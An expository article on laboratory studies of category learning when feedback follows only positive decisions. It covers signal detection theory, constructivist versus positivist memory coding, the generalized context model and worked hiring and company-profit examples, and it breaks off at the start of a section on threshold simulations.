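# Laboratory studies of category learning with feedback only on positive decisions

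## How feedback that follows only positive decisions differs from full feedback

Category learning is how people learn to sort cases into groups, such as sound and unsound loans, or applicants who will and won't do a job well. Psychologists usually study it by having participants judge a long series of cases and telling them the right answer after each one. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the right answer only if they accept a case. An employer finds out over the following months whether a new hire can do the job, but never finds out whether a rejected applicant could have done it. Since the 2000s, a small number of experiments have recreated this situation in the laboratory. Participants sort cases into two categories and see the true category only of the cases they accept.

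Feedback that follows only positive decisions is called selective feedback, or sometimes conditional or decision-contingent feedback. Full feedback, the usual laboratory arrangement, gives an answer after every decision. A positive decision is a decision to act on a case, such as hiring an applicant. Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower (2018), in *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, used passenger screening, where the screener learns the truth about a passenger only by searching. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, adds college admissions and police searches. Such cases are common enough to make the older theory look narrow. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Constructivist Coding* that virtually all cognitive models of learning, judgment and categorization assumed complete and representative feedback.

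### The four results of a yes-or-no decision

An employer's decision to hire or reject an applicant has four possible outcomes. Hiring someone who turns out well is a true positive, or correct acceptance, and hiring someone who turns out badly is a false positive. Rejecting someone who would have done badly is a true negative, or correct rejection, and rejecting someone who would have done well is a false negative.

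Full feedback shows whether each decision was a true positive, a false positive, a correct rejection or a false negative. Selective feedback identifies only the true and false positives, because it follows only positive decisions. For example, an employer who sees only how the people they hire perform can identify a bad hire, but cannot tell whether they were right to reject the other applicants.

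### Evidence, overlap and the decision threshold

To work out how often each result occurs, researchers use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. The theory treats the evidence about a case as a single number. An employer has several cues, say a test score, years of experience and an impression from the interview, and has to boil them down somehow. Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Judgment and Outcome Decomposition*, write this step as a weighted sum. With three cues it is:

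judgment = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + k

Each X is a cue, each b is the weight the employer gives it, and k is a constant tendency toward high or low judgments. The weights can be wrong. For example, many employers probably give the interview too much weight. An employer can also apply the weights inconsistently from day to day. Even correct weights, applied with perfect consistency, leave some uncertainty because the cues do not fully determine how a person will perform.

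The numbers for suitable and unsuitable applicants therefore overlap. In Ghaffarzadegan's model, the unsuitable cases form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the suitable cases form a second curve of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d' ("d prime"). If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is worthless. If d' is 1, the average suitable applicant scores higher than about 84 percent of the unsuitable ones, but the curves still overlap enough to cause many mistakes.

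The employer hires every applicant whose number is at or above a cutoff, called the decision threshold, and rejects the rest. The base rate is the share of all applicants who are truly suitable, and the selection rate is the share the employer hires. The employer sets the selection rate by choosing the threshold but cannot control the base rate and may not know it.

An employer who raises the threshold makes fewer bad hires but rejects more good applicants, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a larger d', meaning better evidence or better use of it, can reduce both errors at once. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. When half the applicants are suitable and the two errors are equally bad, it lies midway between the average for suitable applicants and the average for unsuitable ones.

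The relative weight given to misses and false alarms can greatly change how two decision policies compare. Martinez-Moyano and colleagues simulated judges who watch a computer system for attacks, with 40 attacks among 399 events, and counted one missed attack as heavily as ten false alarms. With a fixed threshold, the simulated judges caught 26 attacks and raised 190 false alarms. With a threshold that shifted in response to outcomes, they caught 31 attacks and raised 243 false alarms. The shifting threshold produced more errors in total, 252 against 204, but the weighted totals were almost equal, at 333 and 330.

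### One hundred applicants

Suppose that 100 people apply, that half of them are suitable, that d' is 1, and that the employer has put the threshold midway, at 0.5. About 69 percent of the suitable applicants score above that point, and so do about 31 percent of the unsuitable ones. In round numbers:

| Result | Applicants | Full feedback | Selective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 35 | seen | seen |
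| False positive | 15 | seen | seen |
| False negative | 15 | seen | hidden |
| Correct rejection | 35 | seen | hidden |

With full feedback, the employer sees 100 outcomes. Half of the applicants were suitable, and the 30 mistakes are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, so the employer has no reason to become stricter or more lenient. With selective feedback, the same employer making the same decisions sees only the outcomes of the 50 applicants hired. About 70 percent of these are good, and they include none of the 15 false negatives. The only mistakes the employer sees are bad hires, which are all reasons to be stricter.

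A larger pool of applicants would give the employer more information, but it would not correct the distortion. With ten times as many applicants, about 70 percent of the hires would still turn out well, against a base rate of 50 percent. The employer's estimate for all applicants depends on what the employer assumes about the missing outcomes. Elwin and colleagues use the term "constructivist coding" for the habit of storing the expected outcome when none appeared. If the rejected applicants were much like the hired ones, 70 percent of all applicants are suitable. If every rejection was correct, only 35 percent are. The true figure lies between these two, and the employer cannot rule out either one from the outcomes of the hires.

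Selection also makes the evidence look less useful than it is. Among all 100 applicants, the suitable ones score one point higher on average than the unsuitable ones. Among the 50 hires, all of whom scored at least 0.5, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.1, a gap of less than 0.4. An employer who compared only good and bad hires would tend to underestimate how well the interview predicts suitability. Selective feedback can thus interfere with learning both how to weigh the cues and where to set the threshold.

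If the employer becomes much stricter and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, hires fall from 50 to about 19. Of those, 15 or 16 turn out well, so the visible success rate rises from about 70 percent to 82. But false negatives rise from 15 to about 35, and the share of all decisions that are correct drops from 69 percent to 62. An employer who learns only how hires turn out would see the success rate improve and miss the drop in overall accuracy, which full feedback would show.

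The base rate also matters. In the simulated attacks with the fixed threshold, only 26 of the 216 alarms (12 percent) were real. A security team that got feedback only on its alarms would see mostly false alarms and might well raise its threshold, without learning that it had already missed 14 attacks.

### Confidence without accuracy

Before these experiments were run, researchers already worried that success of this kind could mislead people. In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, the decision researchers Einhorn and Hogarth noted that many studies had found poor judgment in both experts and laypeople, with no predictive ability at all in some clinical settings, yet people were very confident in their judgment. They asked what kind of experience could fail to lower that confidence, as one would expect experience to do.

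Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), summarizing their earlier argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, note that an employer who trusts a judgment and acts on it cannot then assess how the rejected applicants would have performed. People make this worse by seldom looking for evidence against their beliefs. They also tend to remember outcomes as counts ("many of my hires worked out") rather than proportions, which would require attention to the cases where the event of interest did not occur.

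When employers see only how their hires turn out, their record can look good for reasons that have little to do with skill. One is the base rate. If 80 percent of applicants are suitable, an employer who hires by tossing a coin will find that about 80 percent of the hires do well. Another is the selection rate, since an employer with even modest ability can raise the success rate among hires by hiring fewer people, as the stricter employer did above. The third is the effect of the decision itself. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can pick out the generous tippers and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can tell who is generous. Similarly, an employer who trains and encourages new hires can help them succeed, however well they were chosen.

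The waiter could test his judgment of who will tip well by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, then comparing the tips. But if his judgment is good, the test costs him money, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people would choose to pay for such knowledge even if they understood the problem. An employer would have to hire some applicants who look unsuitable, which costs much more than a lost tip.

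Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these factors with the quality of the person's judgment. They found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. The argument is persuasive, but a model like this shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on how people interpret the outcomes they never see. Someone who remembers that they don't know how the rejected applicants would have performed need not become overconfident.

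Benson and Lepage (2022), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, used the administrative records of a large US retailer to follow managers as they gained experience of hiring workers of different races. Good and bad experiences with Black hires both affected the race of the workers a manager hired later, but the bad experiences had a more lasting effect. Selective feedback would produce this asymmetry, because a manager who keeps hiring from a group sees new outcomes that can correct a mistaken good impression, while a manager who stops sees none that could correct a mistaken bad one. Other explanations are possible, and personnel files do not record how the people who were never hired would have performed.

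### The standard experiment

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides the true category of every case in advance and so can check negative decisions as well as positive ones. The usual experiment begins with a training phase, in which participants say yes or no to a series of cases, each described by a few cues. One group gets full feedback, while the other gets selective feedback and sees the true category only after saying yes. In the test phase, both groups judge further cases without feedback. The experimenter can then count true and false positives and negatives for all participants, including the false negatives that the selective group never saw.

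In the experiment by Elwin and colleagues, as Ghaffarzadegan summarizes it, each group had 32 people. The full-feedback group trained on 120 cases and the selective-feedback group on 240, and both then took a test of 60 cases. If a person says yes half the time, 240 trials of selective feedback yield about as many outcomes as 120 trials of full feedback. A difference between the groups at the test is therefore less likely to reflect a shortage of information. The match is only approximate, since a participant who grows stricter during training sees fewer outcomes.

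Another advantage of the test without feedback is that a yes is better evidence of what the participant believes. During selective training, participants find out what a case is only if they say yes, so a curious participant may accept a doubtful case just to see what it is. That motive disappears once the feedback stops.

Researchers compare the groups on accuracy and on selection rate, and groups can differ on one measure without differing on the other. When half the cases belong to the target category and both kinds of error are equally serious, a person with a well-placed threshold says yes to about half of them. A selection rate well below that suggests the threshold is too high, even if the person has learned the cues as well as others have. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) observe in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* that most experiments of this kind use a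 single base rate, usually 0.5. The convenience of this benchmark may be one reason. In practice, suitable job applicants are often less common than that, and threats among airport passengers are far rarer, so Stewart and colleagues ran their own comparison at base rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

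## The company-profit experiment that introduced constructivist coding

Elwin and colleagues ran their 2007 experiment to find out whether people who learn from selective feedback make worse decisions than people who get full feedback, and what they remember about the cases whose outcomes they never saw.

### Picking profitable companies

Sixty-four participants sat at a computer and predicted how companies would do financially. According to Ghaffarzadegan, each company had four cues, such as its number of staff, each with a value from 0 to 10. A company's result depended on a weighted sum of the four values, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Half of the companies made a profit.

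Two invented companies illustrate what participants had to learn. Company A has values of 8, 6, 3 and 5, starting with the most important cue, for a weighted total of 32 + 18 + 6 + 5 = 61 points. Company B has values of 3, 4, 9 and 6, for a total of 12 + 12 + 18 + 6 = 48. If the values average 5 on every cue, the line between profit and loss falls at about 50 points, so A makes a profit and B makes a loss. But the unweighted values add up to 22 for both companies, so a participant who treats the cues as equally important cannot tell A from B, and one who gives the third cue too much weight will prefer B.

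Chance seems to have played no part in the companies' results, since Ghaffarzadegan lists no upper limit on d' for this task. A participant who had learned the weights perfectly could therefore have sorted every company correctly. Hiring is harder because two applicants with identical cues can turn out differently.

The experiment had a binary and a continuous version. In the binary version, participants selected the companies they expected to make a profit. A continuous judgment is an estimate on a scale, such as the size of a profit, rather than a yes-or-no choice, so only the binary version yields a selection rate.

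The selective-feedback group had 240 training trials and the full-feedback group had 120, so the two groups saw the same number of outcomes only if the selective-feedback group selected half the companies. If its members had selected only a third throughout training, as they did in the test, they would have seen about 80 outcomes. Either way, they looked at twice as many companies as the full-feedback group.

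### Fewer companies selected, with no loss of accuracy

Half of the 60 companies in the test were profitable. Participants trained with full feedback selected 52 percent of the companies (95 percent interval 44 to 60 percent), while those trained with selective feedback selected 33 percent (26 to 41 percent).

More surprisingly, *Constructivist Coding* reports that accuracy was not impaired after selective feedback, contrary to a common concern. This seems hard to reconcile with the selection rates. If half of the companies are profitable and a participant selects only a third of all companies, at least 17 of every 100 decisions must be wrong, however well the participant understands the cues.

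The earlier hiring example shows how both findings can be true. With a d' of 1, hiring 50 of 100 applicants made about 69 percent of all decisions correct. Suppose the employer raises the threshold and hires only 33. The other 17 are borderline cases, about ten of them suitable and seven unsuitable. Rejecting them adds ten false negatives and removes seven false positives, so accuracy falls only to about 67 percent. Two groups of 32 people making 60 judgments each could easily fail to show a difference that small. Chance variation in the judgments alone would give the difference a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and differences in skill between people would add to it.

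A small gain in skill would also cancel the loss. If the stricter employer's d' were 1.14 instead of 1, accuracy would return to 69 percent. Participants in the selective group had seen more companies, which may have helped them. But a misplaced threshold reduces accuracy more when the evidence is better. At a d' of 2, the same drop in the selection rate would lower accuracy from about 84 percent to 79.

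The finding that performance was not impaired is reassuring mainly if all errors count equally. If two groups are equally accurate but one selects fewer companies, that group must have made fewer false positives and more false negatives. The accuracy score would not reveal this difference, which would help an investor for whom buying a bad company is worse than missing a good one, but hurt someone who has to find every member of the target category.

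### Two ways to store a missing outcome

Selective feedback made people stricter. Elwin and colleagues traced this effect to what participants stored in memory when they rejected a company and saw no outcome.

Positivist coding means storing only the outcomes one has observed. Constructivist coding also stores the expected outcome when the actual one isn't observed. People who reject a company expect it to make a loss, so with constructivist coding they remember it as a loss. The names echo a philosophical dispute over whether knowledge consists of observations or is built by the mind.

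Suppose a participant puts too much weight on the third cue and therefore rejects company A, which actually made a profit. With full feedback, the participant would learn about the profit and have a reason to reconsider the cues, but with selective feedback they see no outcome. A positivist then stores nothing about A, while a constructivist remembers it as a company that lost money, and this false memory counts against the next company that resembles A. This matters particularly if people judge new cases by their resemblance to remembered ones, as exemplar models of categorization assume.

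The two kinds of coding also lead to different beliefs about how common good cases are. In the hiring example, where 35 of the 50 hires turned out well, a positivist employer concludes that 70 percent of applicants are suitable, and a constructivist employer concludes that 35 percent are. The true figure is 50 percent.

A single formula covers both estimates. Ghaffarzadegan uses the letter p for the share of missing outcomes that a person counts as positive. In this example:

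believed base rate = (35 + 50p) / 100

The constructivist's p is 0, which gives an estimated base rate of 35 percent. The positivist leaves out the rejected applicants, which has the same effect on the estimate as assuming that they would have done as well as the hires. The positivist's p is therefore in effect 0.7, which gives 70 percent. The correct value of p is 0.3, because 15 of the 50 rejected applicants were suitable. An employer who filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that three in ten rejections were wrong would get the base rate right. The constructivist's mistake is assuming that every rejection was correct, not filling in the missing outcomes.

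### Opposite biases

Because the best threshold depends on the base rate, the two estimates call for different thresholds. If good cases are common, a doubtful case is probably good and deserves a yes. If they are rare, it is probably bad. When both errors are equally serious, signal detection theory gives the best threshold as

threshold = d'/2 + ln((1 − b)/b) / d'

where b is the believed base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. When b is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, which leaves the familiar midway point. A higher b moves the threshold down and a lower b moves it up.

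With a d' of 1, a positivist employer who believed that 70 percent of applicants were suitable would lower the threshold from 0.5 to about −0.35 and hire 77 of the next 100, which is too lenient. A constructivist employer who had seen the same outcomes but believed that 35 percent were suitable would raise it to about 1.12 and hire 29, which is too strict. The selection rate in a later test can therefore show which employer a participant resembles.

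The two biases also develop differently. The lenient employer hires a broader range of applicants and sees many of them turn out badly. This evidence lowers the positivist's estimate from 70 percent to about 63 after this second batch of 100, closer to the truth. The strict employer hires fewer people, so sees less evidence that could correct the bias, and counts even more rejections as correct. The constructivist's estimate therefore falls from 35 percent to about 29.

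Positivist coding is not always the better habit. The table shows what each coding produces when the true base rate is 50 percent and a person accepts half of the cases, with the threshold midway.

| d' | Positivist estimate | Constructivist estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 69% | 35% |
| 2 | 84% | 42% |
| 3 | 93% | 47% |

If the evidence is worthless, a person who accepts half of the cases is in effect drawing a random sample, and the positivist's estimate is exactly right. As the evidence improves, the accepted cases resemble the rest less, and the positivist's estimate becomes less accurate. The constructivist's estimate becomes more accurate, because the assumption that every rejection was correct comes closer to being true, and it is the better of the two once d' exceeds about 0.9. In the company task, nothing limited how good a participant could become, so storing rejected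 companies as losses was fairly sensible.

### How well constructivist coding fitted the results

Elwin and colleagues calculated the selection rates to expect if people stored every rejected company as a loss. They expected 34 percent after selective feedback, almost exactly the observed 33 percent. After full feedback, they expected 48 percent, against the observed 52 percent, which is well within the interval. The full-feedback figure shows that the rest of their account gave reasonable predictions, but it does not test constructivist coding because no outcomes were missing.

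Positivist coding should have pushed the selection rate above 50 percent, but the selective group's interval ends at 41 percent. *Constructivist Coding* concludes that even in a simple task, people reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than just recording the outcomes they observed.

This conclusion is about the average participant. If the published intervals are ordinary intervals for the mean of 32 people, selection rates within the selective group had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. Some members must then have selected half of the companies or more, and others very few. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points in a test of 60 judgments. The group could have contained a minority of positivists, or people who guessed that some of their rejections were mistaken. But selection rates varied about as much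 after full feedback, when everyone saw every outcome, so much of the spread probably reflects differences in how cautious people are in general.

### An earlier result on confidence

Constructivist coding should also make people overconfident. In the hiring example, the constructivist employer remembers 35 good hires and 50 correct rejections, or 85 correct decisions out of 100, when only 70 were correct. A positivist who counted only the hires would remember 35 correct decisions out of 50 and so estimate their accuracy correctly at 70 percent, despite being wrong about the base rate. That match depends on the threshold being midway. If the employer raised the threshold to 1.5, like the stricter employer in the earlier example, about 62 percent of decisions would be correct, but the positivist would estimate 82 percent and the constructivist about 97 percent.

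Fischer and Budescu (2005) had already studied how confidence develops alongside skill, in *When do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* Ninety participants made 1,200 decisions about which category a case belonged to, under three base rates and in three modes called screening, discrimination and classification. The modes differed in how they presented information and in the type of feedback they gave. The screening mode tended to make people overconfident. In the discrimination mode, people learned fast and their confidence closely matched their performance. In the classification mode, detailed feedback slowly but steadily brought confidence and performance into line.

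In most real screening, people learn the truth only about the cases they select. If Fischer and Budescu's screening mode worked like that, constructivist coding would produce the overconfidence they found, which would also fit Einhorn and Hogarth's worry that people can be confident without being accurate. This result is weaker evidence than the company experiment about the effect of missing outcomes, because the modes differed in how they presented information as well as in feedback. Overconfidence also doesn't distinguish constructivist from positivist coding very well, since a positivist with a strict threshold would be overconfident too.

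### What the choices leave open

Ghaffarzadegan points out that Elwin and colleagues did not vary the base rate, which could matter a great deal. If 80 percent of applicants are suitable, an employer with a d' of 1 who starts with the best threshold for that base rate hires about 94 of every 100, of whom 78 do well. A positivist would then estimate that 83 percent of applicants are suitable, and a constructivist 78 percent, so both are nearly right and an experiment could hardly tell them apart. If only 20 percent are suitable, an employer with the same d' and the best threshold for that rate hires about six, of whom four do well. The positivist estimate is then about 60 percent, and the constructivist estimate about 4 percent. An experiment with a base rate of 50 percent gives little idea of how people would handle missing outcomes at either extreme.

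The experiment also used only one kind of task. Each company had four numerical cues, which always counted in the same direction, and participants who learned the weights could judge every company correctly. In such a task, people can reasonably grow more confident about their rejections over time. They might fill in missing outcomes less readily when they know that the cues are poor or have no idea what to expect.

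The most serious problem is that Elwin and colleagues inferred what participants had stored from their later choices, which a different process could also produce. A participant might store nothing about rejected companies and form no belief about the base rate, but adjust their threshold for selecting a company slightly after each visible mistake. With full feedback, bad selections raise the threshold and missed profits lower it, and the two roughly balance. With selective feedback, the participant never sees a missed profit, so every visible mistake is a company that lost money and the threshold gradually rises. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, which shifts a threshold after errors in a similar way, can also reproduce the 33 percent.

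The course of training might help show which process was at work, but Ghaffarzadegan had only the final test results to fit. The selective group also had twice as many training trials as the full-feedback group, so the groups differed in practice as well as feedback. A more direct test would be to ask participants after training how many of the companies they had rejected were profitable. Someone who had stored them all as losses should say hardly any, while someone who had only become cautious might well say they didn't know.

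## Experiments on what memory holds when no outcome was shown

The company experiment showed that people select fewer companies after selective feedback, but it did not show whether they remember the rejected ones as losses. Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010) studied this in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* They used two kinds of selective feedback and tested competing hypotheses about memory with the generalized context model, an established mathematical model of categorization. The results supported constructivist coding, the hypothesis that people store the outcome they consider most likely.

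### Feedback that depends on the outcome

In the company experiment, feedback depended on the participant's decision. Feedback can also depend on how the case turned out, which researchers call outcome-contingent feedback. For example, a student might practise picking stocks on paper and check the results in a magazine that reports only profits. The student learns about every company that made a profit, including those the student rejected, but never learns that a company lost money.

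Suppose the student judges 100 companies, half of them profitable, with the same skill as the employer in the earlier example (a d' of 1 and a threshold midway). The student picks 50, of which 35 make a profit. Feedback on the picks alone would show 35 profits and 15 losses. The magazine instead shows all 50 profits, including 15 from companies the student rejected, and none of the 50 losses.

A positivist reader stores only the 50 profits and so concludes that every company makes a profit. A constructivist correctly remembers 35 of the unreported companies as losses but remembers the 15 bad picks as profits, because they expected profits, which brings the total to 65 profits in 100. A third possibility is graded coding, in which the reader stores how likely a profit seemed at the time, say 30 percent, instead of a definite profit or loss. The table shows how common each reader would think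 profits are. The true figure is 50 percent.

| Coding | Feedback on picks only | Feedback on profits only |
|---|---|---|
| Positivist | 70% | 100% |
| Constructivist | 35% | 65% |
| Graded | 50% | 70% |

Only constructivist coding gives an estimate that is too low when feedback is limited to picks and too high when it is limited to profits. Positivist coding gives an estimate that is too high in both cases. Someone who becomes cautious whenever information is missing should pick fewer companies in both cases. Using both kinds of feedback helps distinguish this caution from constructivist coding, because both predict a low selection rate with feedback on picks only but opposite changes with feedback on profits only.

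*Human Rationality*, a Swedish doctoral thesis on how people learn from experience, reports that people underestimated how common the target category was (a conservative bias) when their own choices limited what they saw. A liberal bias was more likely when the environment limited the information. The thesis uses the term "pseudo-exemplars" for memories filled in when no outcome was shown. It suggests that avoiding risks and sticking to a niche help keep beliefs from changing, and that exaggerated beliefs may be more likely where someone publicizes the good examples and withholds the bad ones.

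The liberal bias needn't appear in every environment that hides outcomes. A magazine that reported only losses should give a constructivist the opposite bias, with an estimate of 35 percent. A student who knows that the magazine reports every profit can infer that an unreported company lost money, which removes the bias.

The reversal is also consistent with one rival explanation, that people store nothing about unseen cases and simply adjust their threshold after each visible mistake. Such a person would become stricter with feedback on picks. With the magazine, the same person would become more lenient, because the only mistakes it reveals are missed profits. To test this explanation, researchers need a model that predicts both judgments of particular cases and the overall selection rate.

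### The generalized context model

The generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, is an exemplar model, meaning that it compares a new case with remembered ones. The traditional alternative is a prototype model, in which people remember only a typical member of each category. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, compare such models with the nearest neighbour classifier, a simple machine-learning method that gives a new case the category of the single most similar stored case. Nosofsky's model instead uses every stored case and gives more weight to the more similar ones.

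Memory holds each past case as a list of cue values together with a category. When a new case arrives, the model first calculates its distance from each stored case. With two cues, the distance between new case i and stored case j is

distance = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂|

Each x is a cue value, and each w is the share of attention the person gives to that cue. The shares add up to 1. If someone ignores the interview, two applicants who differ only in the interview are at distance 0, and the model treats them as identical.

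The model then turns each distance into a similarity:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls exponentially as the distance between cases grows. The sensitivity, c, sets how quickly it falls. If c is 0.5, similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at a distance of 2 and 0.14 at a distance of 4. If c is very large, classification depends almost entirely on the nearest stored case, much as in the nearest neighbour classifier.

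Finally, the probability of a yes is the share of the total similarity that comes from stored positives:

P(yes) = similarity to positives / (similarity to positives + similarity to negatives)

Because the model adds up similarities, the number of stored cases matters as well as how close they are. Ten mediocre matches can outweigh one good one. This makes the model useful for studying missing outcomes, since every rejected case stored as a negative adds only to the denominator of the fraction.

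### Five stored applicants

In this example, an employer gives three quarters of their attention to a test and one quarter to an interview, both scored from 0 to 10. The employer's sensitivity is 0.5. They have hired four people. Ann and Ben did well, and Cal and Dan did badly. Eve then applies with a test score of 3 and an interview score of 5, and Fay applies later with scores of 5 and 8.

| Applicant | Test | Interview | Outcome | Similarity to Eve | Similarity to Fay |
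|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 8 | good | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | good | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 | bad | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Dan | 6 | 2 | bad | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Eve | 3 | 5 | never seen | | 0.32 |

For instance, Eve is one point from Cal on both cues, so the distance between them is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and their similarity is 0.61. Eve's similarity totals 0.36 for the good hires and 0.83 for the bad ones. Her estimated chance of doing well is therefore 0.36 / 1.19, or about 30 percent. The employer rejects her and never learns how she would have performed.

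What the employer thinks of Fay now depends on what memory holds about Eve. The rest of the model stays the same.

- If the employer leaves Eve out, Fay's chance is 0.94 / 1.68, or 56 percent.
- If the employer stores Eve as a bad applicant, her similarity of 0.32 joins the negatives, and Fay's chance falls to 0.94 / 2.00, or 47 percent.
- If the employer stores Eve as 30 percent good, about 0.10 of her similarity counts for Fay and 0.22 against, which gives 52 percent.

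An employer who hires anyone with a better than even chance would hire Fay under the positivist and graded rules but reject her under the constructivist rule.

The bias is clearest when a second applicant has exactly Eve's scores. Without new information, this applicant should get the same 30 percent chance as Eve, and does under positivist and graded coding. Under constructivist coding, the chance drops to 16 percent because the employer now remembers a bad applicant with identical scores. After rejecting five such applicants, the employer would put the chance at about 6 percent without having seen any of their outcomes.

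The error comes from storing a likely outcome as a certain one. Eve had a 30 percent chance of doing well, so it was reasonable to reject her and to expect that she would do badly. But people who remember her simply as bad then use that expectation as a fact in their next judgment. About three in ten rejected applicants like her would have done well, yet constructivist memory stores them all as bad. Psychologists call an outcome that people supply from expectation in this way internal feedback. It would do much less harm if people also remembered how uncertain the outcome was.

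Graded coding requires a person to remember how doubtful each case seemed, and it is hard to distinguish from storing nothing. In *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992) tested a network that links remembered cases to categories and changes the links only when a prediction is wrong. If such a network predicted 30 percent for Eve and then received 30 percent as the answer, there would be no error, so the links would stay the same, as if nothing had been stored. If it received a flat "bad" instead, the links would shift further against her.

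### From model fit to memory

To compare the rules, a researcher fits the model to a participant's judgments under each rule, adjusting the attention weights and the sensitivity, and sees which version fits best. *Modeling Probabilistic Categorization Data* had already used this approach with full feedback. It tested an exemplar model in which people store a case only if they guessed or made an error. That model fitted the data about as well as a network model did, and better than another version of the exemplar model.

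Such comparisons can show which of the candidates is best, but a rule that nobody included may do as well. One example is the rule of storing only guesses and errors. Under selective feedback, the only errors a person can notice are bad picks, so apart from guesses, memory would fill up with bad cases. Under the magazine's policy, it would fill up with missed profits. This rule predicts a conservative bias in the first situation and a liberal bias in the second, as constructivist coding does, but without assuming that people invent outcomes.

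A bigger problem is that the effect of a memory rule depends on the categorization model it is combined with. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) describes a prototype model, in which people store a central tendency for each category and compare a new case only with those. An employer who judged this way would remember the average good applicant, with scores of 7 and 7, and the average bad one, with scores of 5 and 3. Storing Eve as bad moves the bad average to about 4.3 and 3.7, which is further from Fay. With the same weights and sensitivity, Fay's chance rises from 44 percent to 48, whereas the same false memory lowered it in the exemplar model. Conclusions about coding therefore depend on whether participants judge by remembered cases.

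People may not always rely on remembered cases. *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) discusses a theory in which people first try to learn how much weight to give each cue, which works well when the effects of the cues simply add up, and use remembered cases when it doesn't. The effects did add up in the company experiment, so by this theory many participants should have learned the weights. But they were told only whether a company was profitable, which gave them less information about the weights than an exact profit would have, and this may have led them to rely on remembered cases instead.

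Researchers can find out which method people use by testing them on cases that weren't in training. Karlsson and colleagues describe experiments in which participants trained on 11 of 16 kinds of invented bugs, then judged how poisonous all 16 were. Someone who has learned the weight of each feature can recognize that an unfamiliar bug is more poisonous than any in training, but someone who averages over remembered bugs can't give an estimate above the highest one in memory. They found that people sometimes switched to the method that suited the task and sometimes persistently failed to.

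Even this evidence has limits, since different processes can produce similar behaviour. Simulations in *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) show that models which store only individual cases can appear to have learned something abstract first. A good fit is more convincing when the fitted parameters also agree with evidence from outside the model. In a doctoral dissertation on biased guessing, Bott checked what a model's guessing parameters meant by testing whether they were related to the measures they should be and unrelated to others. Asking participants about the cases they had rejected would be a similar check on constructivist coding.

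### Could caution at the test produce the same choices?

Participants in a selective-feedback group reach the test after a long series of rejections, without having learned whether any were mistaken. They might remember this accurately, with nothing false in memory, and decide to say yes only to cases they feel good about. The full version of the generalized context model can represent this caution as a response bias, which multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor for every case. Researchers who leave this bias out have to account for the caution in some other way, and negative pseudo-exemplars are an obvious candidate.

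A uniform response bias and a constructivist memory predict different responses to individual cases. In the hiring example, storing Eve as bad cuts the odds of a yes by 55 percent for an applicant with her exact scores, by 30 percent for Fay, and by 23 percent for an applicant with Ben's scores, whereas uniform caution would cut all three by the same percentage. A test that includes cases both near to and far from the rejected ones could therefore, in principle, distinguish the two. However, someone who is more cautious about unfamiliar types would be most reluctant about applicants like Eve, because nobody like her was ever hired, and this would look much like the effect of a false memory.

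The results with outcome-contingent feedback are better evidence against caution as an explanation, because caution would not lead people to say yes more often when only the losses are hidden. Caution could still explain part of the conservative bias when feedback depends on the decision, but something else would have to cause the liberal bias.

Asking people what they believe is another way to separate belief from caution. *The road not taken* (2026) measured participants' choices and asked them to estimate the contingencies they had experienced. When the outcomes were unpleasant, the choices showed signs of a lasting bias and the estimates were biased too, which suggests that participants' beliefs had changed along with their willingness to take a risk. Neither bias appeared when the outcomes were pleasant. Connor Desai and Kemp found, using restaurant ratings, that people also fill in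 missing information when there are no categories to learn, so the general idea behind constructivist coding doesn't depend on the context model.

If constructivist coding is right and people store their expectations whenever feedback is missing, their judgments should keep changing during a test without feedback, as the estimate for Eve's scores did when it fell from 30 percent to 16. Lee, Le Pelley and Lovibond (2021), in *Nonreactive testing*, looked for such changes in experiments on causal learning. Withholding feedback for a block of trials had no effect on participants' causal ratings. When the screen showed a question mark in place of the outcome, the ratings moved toward the middle of the scale, the opposite of what growing certainty would produce.

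The standard test phase therefore seems to measure what people have learned without changing it much. This result fits less well with constructivist coding, but the two findings may be compatible. People who know that the experimenter has stopped giving answers have no particular reason to infer anything from the missing answers, while someone who has just rejected an applicant has already guessed the outcome. If so, deciding may be what turns an expectation into a memory. The question mark result also suggests that explicitly reminding people that the outcome is unknown may help them remain uncertain about it.

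## A simulation of how the decision threshold moves

In Ghaffarzadegan's 2008 simulation, a person remembers only one number, the decision threshold, whereas in the generalized context model a person remembers every case. The simulated person shifts the threshold slightly after each decision that seems to have been wrong. Ghaffarzadegan wanted to know how far missing feedback would move the threshold, and whether this could explain why people selected only 33 percent of the companies in the 2007 experiment.

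### From a decision to a correction

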